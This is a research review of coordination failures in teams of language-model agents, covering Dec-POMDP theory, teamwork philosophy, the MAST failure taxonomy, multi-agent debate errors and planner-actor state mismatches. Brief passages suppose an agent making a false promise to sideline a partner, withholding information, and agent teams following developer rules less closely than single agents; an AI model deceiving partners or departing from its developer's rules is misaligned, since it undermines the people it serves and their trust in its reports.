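# Partner Misalignment in Teams of Language-Model Agents

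## What partner misalignment means

Partner misalignment is behaviour by an agent in a shared task that conflicts with its partners' plans or with the true state of the environment, whether or not anyone intends it. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text) that runs in a loop, reading observations, keeping a history, and choosing actions or messages. Developers now assign several agents to the same job in fields such as software engineering, research and customer service, and the agents can interfere with each other's work.

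Researchers use several names for partner misalignment: inter-agent misalignment, belief misalignment, state mismatch and coordination failure. These terms do not all refer to the same events. A state mismatch occurs when two agents give contradictory reports of the same facts, as when a planning agent and the agent carrying out its plan disagree about where an object is. Agents can also fail to coordinate without contradicting each other, and taxonomies based on records of agent teams list many other kinds of failure.

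For example, two agents, A and B, have to fetch a red box and a blue box from shelves in different rooms. Each box is worth one point to the team, and each agent has time for one trip. If A brings the red box and B the blue one, the team scores two points.

Suppose A and B both go for the red box, each expecting the other to take the blue one. One of them comes back with nothing. Both knew where the boxes were, but each was wrong about what its partner would do.

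Now suppose A set off early and has already brought in the red box. B was in another room, so it still believes the red box is on its shelf and walks there. Nobody fetches the blue box, and the team again scores one, this time because B was wrong about the environment.

B might also tell A "I'll get the blue box" and then not do it. Relying on this message, A takes the red box, and the blue one never arrives. B has broken a commitment. A commitment is an agent's statement to its partner that it will take a certain action, and the partner may rely on it. The score is one in all of these cases, so nobody can identify the cause from the score.

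### The agent loop

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop step by step. At time *t* the environment is in a true state *s*, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent has a goal and a belief state *b*, which is its picture of the environment. It uses both to form a plan, then turns the plan into an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation (a partial view of that state), stores it in memory, and revises *b*. In a team, the agent also broadcasts a message to others. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) puts the message before the action and has each agent revise its beliefs twice, once after observing the environment and once after hearing from its partners. In the second revision, B can learn about the missing red box without walking to the shelf.

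For language-model agents, most of this is text. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studies a simulated household in which a robot and a humanoid share chores. At each planning step, an agent's model receives a prompt containing the task instruction, a written map of what the agent has seen, the available tools, and the history of its own thoughts and actions. The model replies with a thought and a structured action. The harness, the software that supplies a model with its tools, memory, messages and workspace, carries out the action and appends the result to the history.

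Such a loop doesn't have to store beliefs as probabilities. Researchers infer a language-model agent's beliefs from what it reports or does, and these can conflict. For example, B might write that the red box is gone but still go to the box's shelf.

### Two gaps

The standard mathematical model of the situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, introduced to study how hard such problems are. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. For two agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write the model as

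*M* = ⟨*S*, *A*₁, *A*₂, *P*, *R*, Ω₁, Ω₂, *O*, *T*⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the box task |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | possible states of the environment | where the boxes and the agents are |
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | actions open to each agent | go to the red shelf, go to the blue shelf, wait |
| *P*(*s*′ \| *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) | probability that the two actions lead from *s* to *s*′ | a box leaves its shelf when an agent picks it up |
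| *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) | reward to the team as a whole | one point per box |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | observations each agent can receive | what is visible from where the agent stands |
| *O*(*o*₁, *o*₂ \| *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) | probability of each pair of observations | an agent at a shelf sees whether the box is there |
| *T* | number of time steps | enough for one trip each |

A local policy δᵢ maps everything agent *i* has observed so far to its next action. A joint policy is a pair (δ₁, δ₂), and solving the problem means finding the pair with the highest expected total reward. The agents share one reward, but each must act only on its own observations. This is harder than ordinary partial observability because the partners see different parts of the environment.

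This report distinguishes two gaps. The first is between an agent's belief about the state and the actual state. The second is between the policy the agent attributes to its partner and the policy the partner actually follows. The distinction is a convenient way to sort experiments and is not established in the literature.

The team can lose points because of the second gap even when the first is zero. Let *p* be the probability that B goes for the red box. The team can expect 2 − *p* points if A goes for red and 1 + *p* if A goes for blue, so A should choose red only when *p* is below one half. Suppose the true *p* is 0.9 but A estimates it at 0.1. A then goes for red, and the team expects 1.1 points instead of 1.9, even if A has perfect knowledge of the shelves.

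The closest formal precedent for this split is the interactive POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011). In this framework, an agent's beliefs range over pairs of a physical state and a model of the other agent. The model contains the other agent's observation history and a function from such histories to action probabilities. An ordinary single-agent model can only treat the partner's behaviour as noise in the environment, so the agent cannot learn about its partner from repeated interactions. Modelling the partner creates a regress, because A's model of B may include B's beliefs about A, which include A's beliefs about B, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite depth so that a computer can approximate a solution.

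The underlying ability is to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to act on that inference. Psychologists call it theory of mind, a term that goes back to Premack and Woodruff in 1978. A simple example is predicting that B will walk to an empty shelf because B did not see A remove the box.

The second gap can hardly arise in a Dec-POMDP. The model assumes that someone computes the joint policy centrally before the task begins and gives each agent its half, so A knows what B would do in any situation. The two agents in the household simulation have no such agreement. A separate language-model planner controls each agent, and each must work out the other's policy during the task. A broken commitment also belongs to the second gap, although here a message from the partner caused it.

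Measurements usually capture only part of partner misalignment. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define the conflict rate as the share of joint planning steps at which both agents choose the same action on the same target. This counts two agents heading for the red box, but not an agent heading for an empty shelf or one that breaks its promise by standing still. Their measure of shared belief can miss outdated beliefs. It compares the sets of objects that each agent has seen or heard about, and objects are never removed from these sets, so two agents that have both seen the red box match on it even if one doesn't know that it has since moved.

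### What communication could do in principle

Bernstein and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy earns a reward of at least *K* within *T* steps. For one agent that sees the whole state, the problem is complete for P, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. For one agent that sees only part of the state, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. For two or more agents with separate views, it is complete for NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The two-agent problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and any exact algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

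If an agent receives one of two possible observations at each of five steps, it can have 62 different observation histories. With three actions to choose from after each history, it has 3⁶² possible policies, or about 4 × 10²⁹. An exhaustive search for two such agents would have to consider every pair of policies, one for each agent.

In the proof, the environment picks two squares on a huge grid, shows one to each agent, and asks each for a tile. The team is penalized if the squares are the same but the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours but the tiles are incompatible. Avoiding the penalty is hard because neither agent knows which square the other saw. Each therefore needs an answer for every square, and the two sets of answers must form one consistent tiling of the entire grid. If the agents could compare squares first, they would only need two tiles that fit each other, which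 is easy.

Pynadath and Tambe showed that when agents can exchange messages without penalty, the team's problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, because the team can act as a single agent that sees all the observations and picks all the actions. If the pooled observations also determine the state completely, the problem becomes P-complete. They also proved that when messages carry no penalty, no messaging policy, including silence or lying, earns the team more than having every agent report what it truly observed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür cite the same result as their reason for expecting dialogue to help language-model agents.

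In the box task, A's report that the red shelf is empty closes the first gap. If the agents share a joint policy, it also closes the second, since B can work out what A will do from the same information. Goldman and Zilberstein prove a version of this. When the pooled observations determine the state and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than one for exchanging observations. They leave commitments, instructions (which constrain what the receiver does next) and feedback to later work. But agents without an agreed policy need some message of this kind. A can know where both boxes are without knowing which one B will pick. B can settle this by saying "I'll get the blue one", provided that B means it and does it.

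These theorems show what communication makes possible under strong assumptions. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, messages arrive instantly and without error, everyone remembers everything, and all members want exactly what the team wants. Goldman and Zilberstein add that when sending messages is penalized, the worst-case complexity is as bad as it was without them. One version of the household simulation has such a penalty, because sending a message uses up a step that the agent could have spent moving. The results also concern worst cases of optimal planning, so they cannot explain why two capable agents would collide over two boxes, a task simple enough for a child to plan. If agents fail at it, they more likely didn't say what would have helped, or said it and nobody acted on it.

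### Older accounts of teamwork

Recent papers on language-model agents borrow much of their vocabulary from older work on how teamwork differs from people merely acting at the same time. The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity is a common starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates it with two people who each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. For Bratman, they share an intention only if each also intends that their subplans mesh, meaning that both plans can be carried out together. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that he requires only the intention to mesh, and people can have it and still fail completely. Two agents that both mean to split the boxes and both go for red would be in this position, so partners can be misaligned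 even when they are cooperating.

Accounts of joint intention, developed mainly by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque around 1991, put more weight on what partners owe each other. Their example contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate using signs, with a convoy, where they share a goal. Members of a team with a joint commitment mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and mutually know that they all want it achieved. If one member privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, that member may stop pursuing it but takes on a new commitment to make the discovery known to the whole team.

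*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists failures that occurred without this rule in a military simulation, where software pilots flew up to eight attack helicopters as a company. One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew to the battle position, leaving its teammates at the home base. In another case, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home without the rest of the company. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. This last failure is almost identical to the stale box example, while the company waiting for the crashed scout had a wrong model of a partner.

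Tambe's team first wrote special coordination plans for each case, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. His alternative, STEAM, gave every pilot agent the same general model of teamwork, written as about 300 domain-independent rules. The agents formed joint intentions for team activities, monitored whether those activities were still achievable, and told each other when an activity ended. They also weighed the burden of sending a message against the incoherence that silence might cause, a tradeoff missing from joint intentions theory.

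Philosophers disagree about how binding such commitments are. Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody may withdraw from a shared activity without the others' agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some find this implausible and would let a participant revise the plan alone when circumstances change. The joint-intentions rule falls between these positions and is the most useful of the three for judging agents. If B finds the blue room locked and says so, A can adjust; otherwise A keeps relying on a promise that B knows it can't keep.

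Common ground, the remaining borrowed term, comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose 1996 work on language Dongre and Hakkani-Tür cite. It is the information that all partners hold and know that the others hold. The second condition matters because partners can hold the same information and still fail to coordinate. For example, A and B might each notice, separately, that a stranger has taken the red box. Each supposes that the other hasn't noticed and will walk to the red shelf, so each goes for the blue box, and they collide over it. Their beliefs about the environment were correct and identical, but they lacked common ground, which one sentence from either of them would have supplied.

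### Error, intent and the people the team serves

The definition of partner misalignment deliberately includes behaviour that nobody intended. When B promises the blue box and doesn't bring it, B may have lost the promise because its history grew too long, changed its plan without telling A, or made the promise to get A out of the way. All three leave the same record, a message without the promised action. To establish intent, a researcher needs more evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or an experiment that gives the agent a goal of its own. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as selfless members with one shared reward, so their theorems, including the one about honest reporting, don't cover teammates that diverge on purpose.

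Conflict with a partner also differs from conflict with the people the team works for. The reward *R* in a Dec-POMDP is whatever the designer wrote down. If the red box holds a neighbour's medicine and should have stayed on its shelf, two agents that fetch both boxes without any misunderstanding earn the full reward but do harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 consultancy and software tasks, teams of agents did better on business goals than a single agent running the same model, but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. They deliberately claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model will show the gap.

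## Failure patterns found in records of agent teams

In the box task, the team scored one point whichever way the agents went wrong, so finding out what happened requires reading the record of the run. This record, called a trace, contains every agent's messages, written reasoning, actions and tool outputs in order. Researchers collect traces from many runs, sort the failures in a sample by hand, check that different people sort them alike, and then have a language model label the rest.

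Most recent work of this kind starts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the taxonomy, which is based on runs of popular frameworks for agent teams. Two of these frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents acting as programmers, testers and managers.

### From traces to labels

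Six annotators read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without starting from a list of failures. They noted what went wrong, compared each case with earlier ones, and merged or split their categories until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Sociologists call this approach grounded theory.

The annotators then had to show that the categories weren't just one reader's impressions. Raw agreement is a poor check, because people agree by chance about anything rare. If two people each tick a failure mode on one trace in ten at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

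κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. The random tickers score zero, and perfect agreement scores one. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 on 15 traces, after rounds of discussion in which they rewrote the definitions. This is good evidence that people who helped to shape the scheme can apply it consistently. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could.

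OpenAI's o1 labeled the remaining traces, using the definitions and some examples. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, but this overstates its accuracy because most modes are absent from most traces. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It found about 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and roughly one in six of the failures it marked was wrong. The released dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, so most of its labels come from a model with about this error rate.

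Other attempts at automatic labelling give more reason for caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, had three additional models judge the same runs, and these judges disagreed about the finer categories of failure. They saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, so their task was harder than o1's.

### What MAST found

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The inter-agent misalignment category accounts for 32.3% of all failure labels in the dataset.

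| Mode | Meaning | Example in the box task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | After the agents have split the boxes, B asks A what the task is | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | A reads "I'll get the box" and sets off without asking which one | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the objective | B starts tidying the shelves | 7.4% |
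| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that would affect a partner's decision | A has taken the red box and tells nobody | 0.8% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what a partner told it | A reports that the red shelf is empty, and B goes there anyway | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own stated reasoning | B writes that the red box is gone, then walks to its shelf | 13.2% |

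A case of withholding comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps in which a supervisor agent directs one agent per app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried to log in with the wrong credentials.

The largest category, system design, accounts for 44.2% of labels. It covers repeating steps already done (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%) and disobeying an assigned role (1.5%). Verification failures account for another 23.5% and include checking the result incorrectly (9.1%), checking it only partly or not at all (8.2%) and ending the run too early (6.2%).

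Most of the 32.3% comes from failures that don't require a partner, so the figure is not the share of failures in which agents misunderstood each other. A single agent working alone can drift off task or contradict its own reasoning, and those two modes account for 20.6 of the 32.3 points. Withholding information and ignoring a partner's input, which do require a partner, account for 2.7. The category also misses some partner misalignment, since an agent that forgets a promise because its history was cut short could be counted under system design.

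Secondary sources report different figures because the taxonomy changed between versions. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five systems with four annotators and listed 18 failure modes in four categories. A later abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* lists 14 modes in three categories but reports only about 1,000 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still uses an earlier version's figure of 36.94% for inter-agent misalignment.

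All of these numbers describe 2025 systems running models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs by newer models, and incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 50%. (The paper also prints a share for each mode, but these match MAST's own figures and can't count as a second measurement.)

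It is less clear whether another team would have arrived at the same categories. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped the error categories of 27 papers into six clusters. They were somewhat reassured by how well MAST's categories fit, but concede that other researchers might draw the boundaries differently. Only two of the 27 papers dealt mainly with multi-agent coordination, so the overlap is weak evidence for this part of the scheme. The categories also depend on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents with private states, drops conversation reset, step repetition and lost history because these require the agents to share a process.

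### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

MAST includes teams that write software, solve maths problems and operate apps. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) covers only debate. In most of its runs, three, five or seven agents first answered a question independently. They then saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator chose the final answer.

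The questions came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, coding and general knowledge. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. A small OpenAI model summarized each trace and proposed failure tags, and later steps sorted the tags into six broad categories fixed in advance. A debate can fall under several categories.

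| Category | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Coordination and orchestration | 1,702 | 53.0% |
| Tool and evidence use | 1,430 | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and task understanding | 1,390 | 43.3% |
| Communication and deliberation | 456 | 14.2% |

The two most common specific failures were sticking to a wrong framing after a correction (62.1%) and premature consensus (59.6%), in which agents follow the majority without checking the answer. Poor information sharing appeared in only 29 debates. Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first see the others' responses.

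The top figure, a recovery failure rate near 95%, results largely from how the sample was chosen. A recovery failure means that the group encountered an error, disagreement or chance of correction and didn't end up with the better-supported answer. Debates usually continue past the first round because the agents disagree, and every debate in the sample ended with a wrong answer.

Counting answers avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about what went wrong. Across the six datasets without coding tasks, the first-round majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group corrected it about a third of the time. When the first majority was correct, the group abandoned it in about 9% of cases, so the debates did more good than harm on average. But an agent that was right and outnumbered seldom prevailed. In seven-agent teams, the group overrode a correct minority in 17.7% of debates,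 and a correct minority was followed by a correct final answer in 2.5%.

To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors without seeing the taxonomy, and 98.1% of these errors fitted one of the six categories. Compared with the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalizes both missed and false labels. Off-the-shelf models asked to label whole traces directly did much worse, especially on the specific failures.

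Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. They conclude that recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them. That may be right, but they labelled the two groups differently. For failed debates, they prompted the labelling model to describe how each agent had contributed to the failure. For successful ones, they didn't give the model the outcome, and it had the option of reporting no errors.

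A smaller test in the same paper suggests that this difference matters. It used 304 debates, paired so that each pair had one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. A single model annotated them without seeing the outcomes. Premature consensus appeared about equally often in correct and incorrect debates, so the label doesn't mean that a debate will fail. Some of the original gap may have come from harder questions and some from the prompt.

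These 304 debates also served to test how well a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, could predict after each round whether a given error would begin in the next one. The model received 40 features describing how the agents' answers split and changed and how confident the agents claimed to be, but not the text of their messages.

| Error | Correct warnings | Errors caught in advance | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warns |
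|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

Recall was 69–74%, which falls short of the "very high recall" claimed in the paper's introduction. For failed recovery, the model does only slightly better than never issuing a warning. It does best on the third error, but a much simpler rule, warning whenever an agent abstains, is competitive there. That rule catches 92% of cases, and 74% of its warnings are correct. The forecasts also concern when an error begins, and the errors were spread almost evenly over correct and incorrect debates. The method has not been tested as a predictor of whether the team will fail.

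Debate is also a narrow kind of teamwork. The agents exchange arguments about a question with a known answer, and no agent's actions change the environment for the others. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus doesn't fully cover agents that work through shared files, memory or tools, where a partner can break a promise or overwrite another agent's work.

### Recorded failures as theory-of-mind questions

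If some recorded failures come from misjudging a partner, it should be possible to turn them into questions about what the partner knew. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, a pilot study from September 2026, tried this with MAST's traces. They kept a trace only if it met four conditions:

- a partner had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge
- another agent acted without taking it into account
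- the trace contained enough evidence to identify a better action
- a reasonably clear question and answer could be written about it

In one MetaGPT trace, a coder agent writes a daily schedule for cron, a program that runs jobs at set times, and puts a full clock time where the format allows only an hour from 0 to 23. A tester agent then checks whether the job runs on schedule without checking the format. The reference answer to the question about this trace is that the coder believes the clock time is valid and the tester should check the field first. A model that doesn't know cron's format would fail this question however well it reasons about partners.

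Ishfaq and Melo coded 242 traces that carried an inter-agent misalignment label and got 39 usable items, or 16%. Another 146 couldn't be converted into items, 21 were ambiguous, and 36 had no suitable partner whose state was at issue. They had already excluded all 258 traces from the AG2 framework after sampling eight and finding no partner belief at issue in any of them. In AG2, one agent solves maths problems and the other only executes code.

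This is the pilot's most useful result because it gives a rough idea of how often MAST's label marks a clear misjudgement of a partner. It doesn't estimate how many failures involve theory of mind, since a trace can also drop out because its evidence is incomplete. But it is consistent with the earlier point that a lone agent could do much of what the category describes.

To check their coding, the two authors independently sorted 18 traces and agreed on 17, for a kappa of 0.92. The eight AG2 traces were easy cases. On the other ten, they agreed on nine, for a kappa of about 0.84, which is still high but based on very few traces.

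They then used the 39 items to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. The method samples several answers to each question and shifts the model towards those that score better. They tested the trained model on 28 new items from a different framework, alongside the untrained model and a version trained on questions from an existing coordination benchmark. All three gave identical answers and passed two items, because the learning rate was so low that training barely changed the weights.

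Even the two passes are weak evidence, because the scoring counted overlapping word sequences between the model's answer and the reference, so an answer could pass on phrasing alone. The training items came mostly from software projects, while the test items came from general research questions, and nobody rechecked the reference answers for the test. Ishfaq and Melo say that the experiment cannot establish a training effect. It also doesn't show how a strong model would do on such items.

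### What a label leaves open

A failure mode can make up a smaller share of one team's failure labels than another's and still occur more often per task. Suppose two teams each attempt 100 tasks. The first receives 10 failure labels, five of them (50%) for ignoring a partner's input. The second receives 120 labels, 12 of them (10%) for ignored input, so its agents ignored their partners more than twice as often. Shares also depend on how common the other modes are. If a developer stops agents from repeating steps, the share of every other mode will rise, even if nothing else has changed.

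A failed run can also carry several labels, which don't show which failure mattered. In the failed debates Pitre and colleagues studied, consensus and recovery failures occurred together 78.6% of the time. They found that agents were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction after premature consensus as in comparable debates without it, but premature consensus was also more likely after an ignored correction. They note that such patterns don't establish causes. A hard question could produce both errors.

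The label for ignored input can also fit behavior that has different causes. Suppose A tells B that the red shelf is empty, and B goes there anyway. A's message may have dropped out of B's history, or B may have read it but trusted its own older observation. B may also have believed A and gone for another reason. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context.

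More annotators can't resolve this, because they would all be reading the same trace. An experimenter can resolve it by stopping the run after the message arrives and asking B where the red box is. If B names the shelf, it either missed the message or didn't believe it. Repeating the message just before B acts would help distinguish these cases. If B answers correctly and still walks to the shelf, then its belief about the box isn't the problem, if its report can be trusted.

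### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues argue that better underlying models alone won't remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams to human organizations, in which capable people can still fail badly if the structure is flawed. Their main experimental support comes from changing a team's design while keeping the model fixed. With GPT-4o, ChatDev completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 34.4% when the roles were described more clearly and 40.6% when the agents used a different pattern of communication.

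This shows that design matters for a given model, but not how a better model would perform with the old design. Even the best version failed on most of the tasks, so the changes Cemri and colleagues tried weren't enough.

Pitre and colleagues offer some support. In their controlled comparisons, changing the model, team size, roles or hierarchy had no detectable effect on the rate of premature consensus or ignored corrections. But all the agents in their debates ran open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and they compared models on only one dataset. Letting agents retrieve evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

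The MetaGPT traces in ToMAS suggest that the kind of failure may shift as models improve. None of the 86 traces from CodeLlama, an older coding model, gave a usable question about a partner, often because the agents echoed their prompts or got stuck in loops. Of the 53 traces from GPT-4o, 28 gave one. Misjudging a partner can cause a task to fail only if the agent gets through the basics first, so better models could fail less often overall while a larger share of their remaining failures involved partners. Ishfaq and Melo warn against concluding that the model caused the difference, because nobody controlled the tasks or the mix of failures.

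The claim that better models won't suffice could be tested directly by running successive generations of models in the same unmodified framework, on the same tasks, and counting how often each failure occurs per task. Until someone does this with current models, the claim is a reasonable conjecture, supported mostly by evidence that design helps.

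## Disagreement about the state of the environment

An agent can do what its partner asks and still ruin the plan if the two interpret the same scene differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. A planner agent sets a short-term goal, and an actor agent chooses the moves. The correct moves are right, then up, but the actor thinks the upper box is one column further right than it is. It pushes right twice and creates a deadlock, a position from which the puzzle can't be solved.

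When agents disagree about the state of the environment, someone who sees only their moves might blame disobedience or bad planning. One way to check for disagreement, suggested in the previous section, is to stop a run and ask an agent what it believes. The September 2026 planner-actor study does something similar with both agents each time the planner hands over to the actor.

### Asking both agents what they see

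The study uses 200 Sokoban levels and 150 levels of MiniGrid, in which an agent finds keys, opens doors and avoids obstacles such as lava. A program can read the true state of these grid puzzles. Sixteen pairs of models attempted every level eight times. In each pair, the planner looks at the board and issues a sub-goal, such as standing to the left of a box. The actor looks at the same board, takes one action at a time, and returns control when it finishes or gets stuck.

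Each agent fills in a short form about the board along with its sub-goal or action. On the Sokoban form, it records the number of boxes, targets, and boxes already on targets, and what lies directly above, to the right of, below and to the left of the player. The MiniGrid form covers keys, doors and the square ahead. Every field has a fixed set of permitted answers, so a program can compare two forms without a model to interpret them. Neither agent sees the other's form before completing its own, and the board does not change between the two.

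If *v*ₚ[*f*] is the planner's answer in field *f* and *v*ₐ[*f*] the actor's, then

*d* = 1 if *v*ₚ[*f*] ≠ *v*ₐ[*f*] for at least one field *f*, and *d* = 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues call *d* = 1 a planner-actor state mismatch. The mismatch rate *D* is the average of *d* over all handoffs where both forms are valid. Computing *D* doesn't require the true state, but these puzzles reveal that state, so the researchers could also check whether each form was correct.

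This measure can count harmless disagreements and miss harmful ones. One differing answer is enough for a mismatch, so miscounting the targets matters as much as overlooking a wall, even if only the wall affects the next move. The Sokoban form also has no coordinates, so a box misplaced by one column shows up only if the error changes what lies next to the player. The measure may therefore miss the misplaced box in the opening example. The forms are also only proxies for what a model takes the state to be, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

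### How often the readings differ

The table shows half of the 16 pairs. In the text condition, a written description of the board replaced the screenshot. Sol and Terra are two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic models, and the Kimi and Qwen models come from Chinese developers.

| Planner → actor | Mismatch, images | Mismatch, text | Success, images | Success, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
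| Opus 5 → Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| Opus 5 → Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% | 33.2% | 72.1% |
| Sol → Sol | 41.6% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
| Sol → Terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K3 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% | 48.4% | 12.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B → Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 89.8% | 8.7% | 20.8% |

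For the strongest models, most of the disagreement comes from reading images. Two copies of Sol disagreed at 41.6% of handoffs when they saw screenshots and at 2.5% when they read text. Some weaker models disagreed about as often either way, or more often with text. The models ran without extended reasoning in these tests, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain with it on.

In unequal pairs, much of the mismatch occurs because one agent misreads the board more often than the other. If only one agent's form is correct, the two forms must differ. With Opus 5 as planner and Sonnet 5 as actor, the planner's form was correct at 87.6% of handoffs and the actor's at 37.5%. This difference in accuracy accounts for mismatches at a minimum of about 50% of handoffs, compared with the 64.0% observed.

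Two copies of one model can also differ by chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, Li and colleagues took 300 scenes, kept each role's input fixed, and sampled eight replies from the planner and eight from the actor, using the same model for both. They then compared disagreement between the roles with disagreement within each role:

excess = *D*(planner, actor) − ½ [*D*(planner, planner) + *D*(actor, actor)].

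For Opus 5, the planner's replies disagreed with each other 25.8% of the time and the actor's 29.1%, but the planner and actor disagreed 50.3% of the time, an excess of 22.8 points over the average of the first two rates. For Sol, the corresponding rates were 35.4%, 41.5% and 46.4%, an excess of only about 8 points, so most of the disagreement between a Sol planner and a Sol actor would also appear if the same role were asked twice. The excess was reliably above zero for all eight models tested with images, so the role itself makes some difference. Either the different instructions or the partly different earlier frames that the planner and actor receive could explain this. With text, the excess for Opus 5 was only about 3 points.

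### Whether mismatch causes failure

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the study's failed runs and found at least one mismatch in 85.0% of them. The actor departed from its sub-goal in 31.1% of failed runs, some of which also contained a mismatch. Another 8.4% failed because the models lacked the ability to plan or execute the task. Mismatches appeared in 48.2% of the failed runs of two Kimi K3 agents and in more than 98% of those of the weakest Qwen pair.

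The 85.0% means little without the corresponding figure for successful runs, which the paper doesn't give. The closest available figure is for runs in which the actor followed every sub-goal, 82.9% of which contained a mismatch. But those runs include both successes and failures, so the figure doesn't show whether mismatch is less common when the team succeeds.

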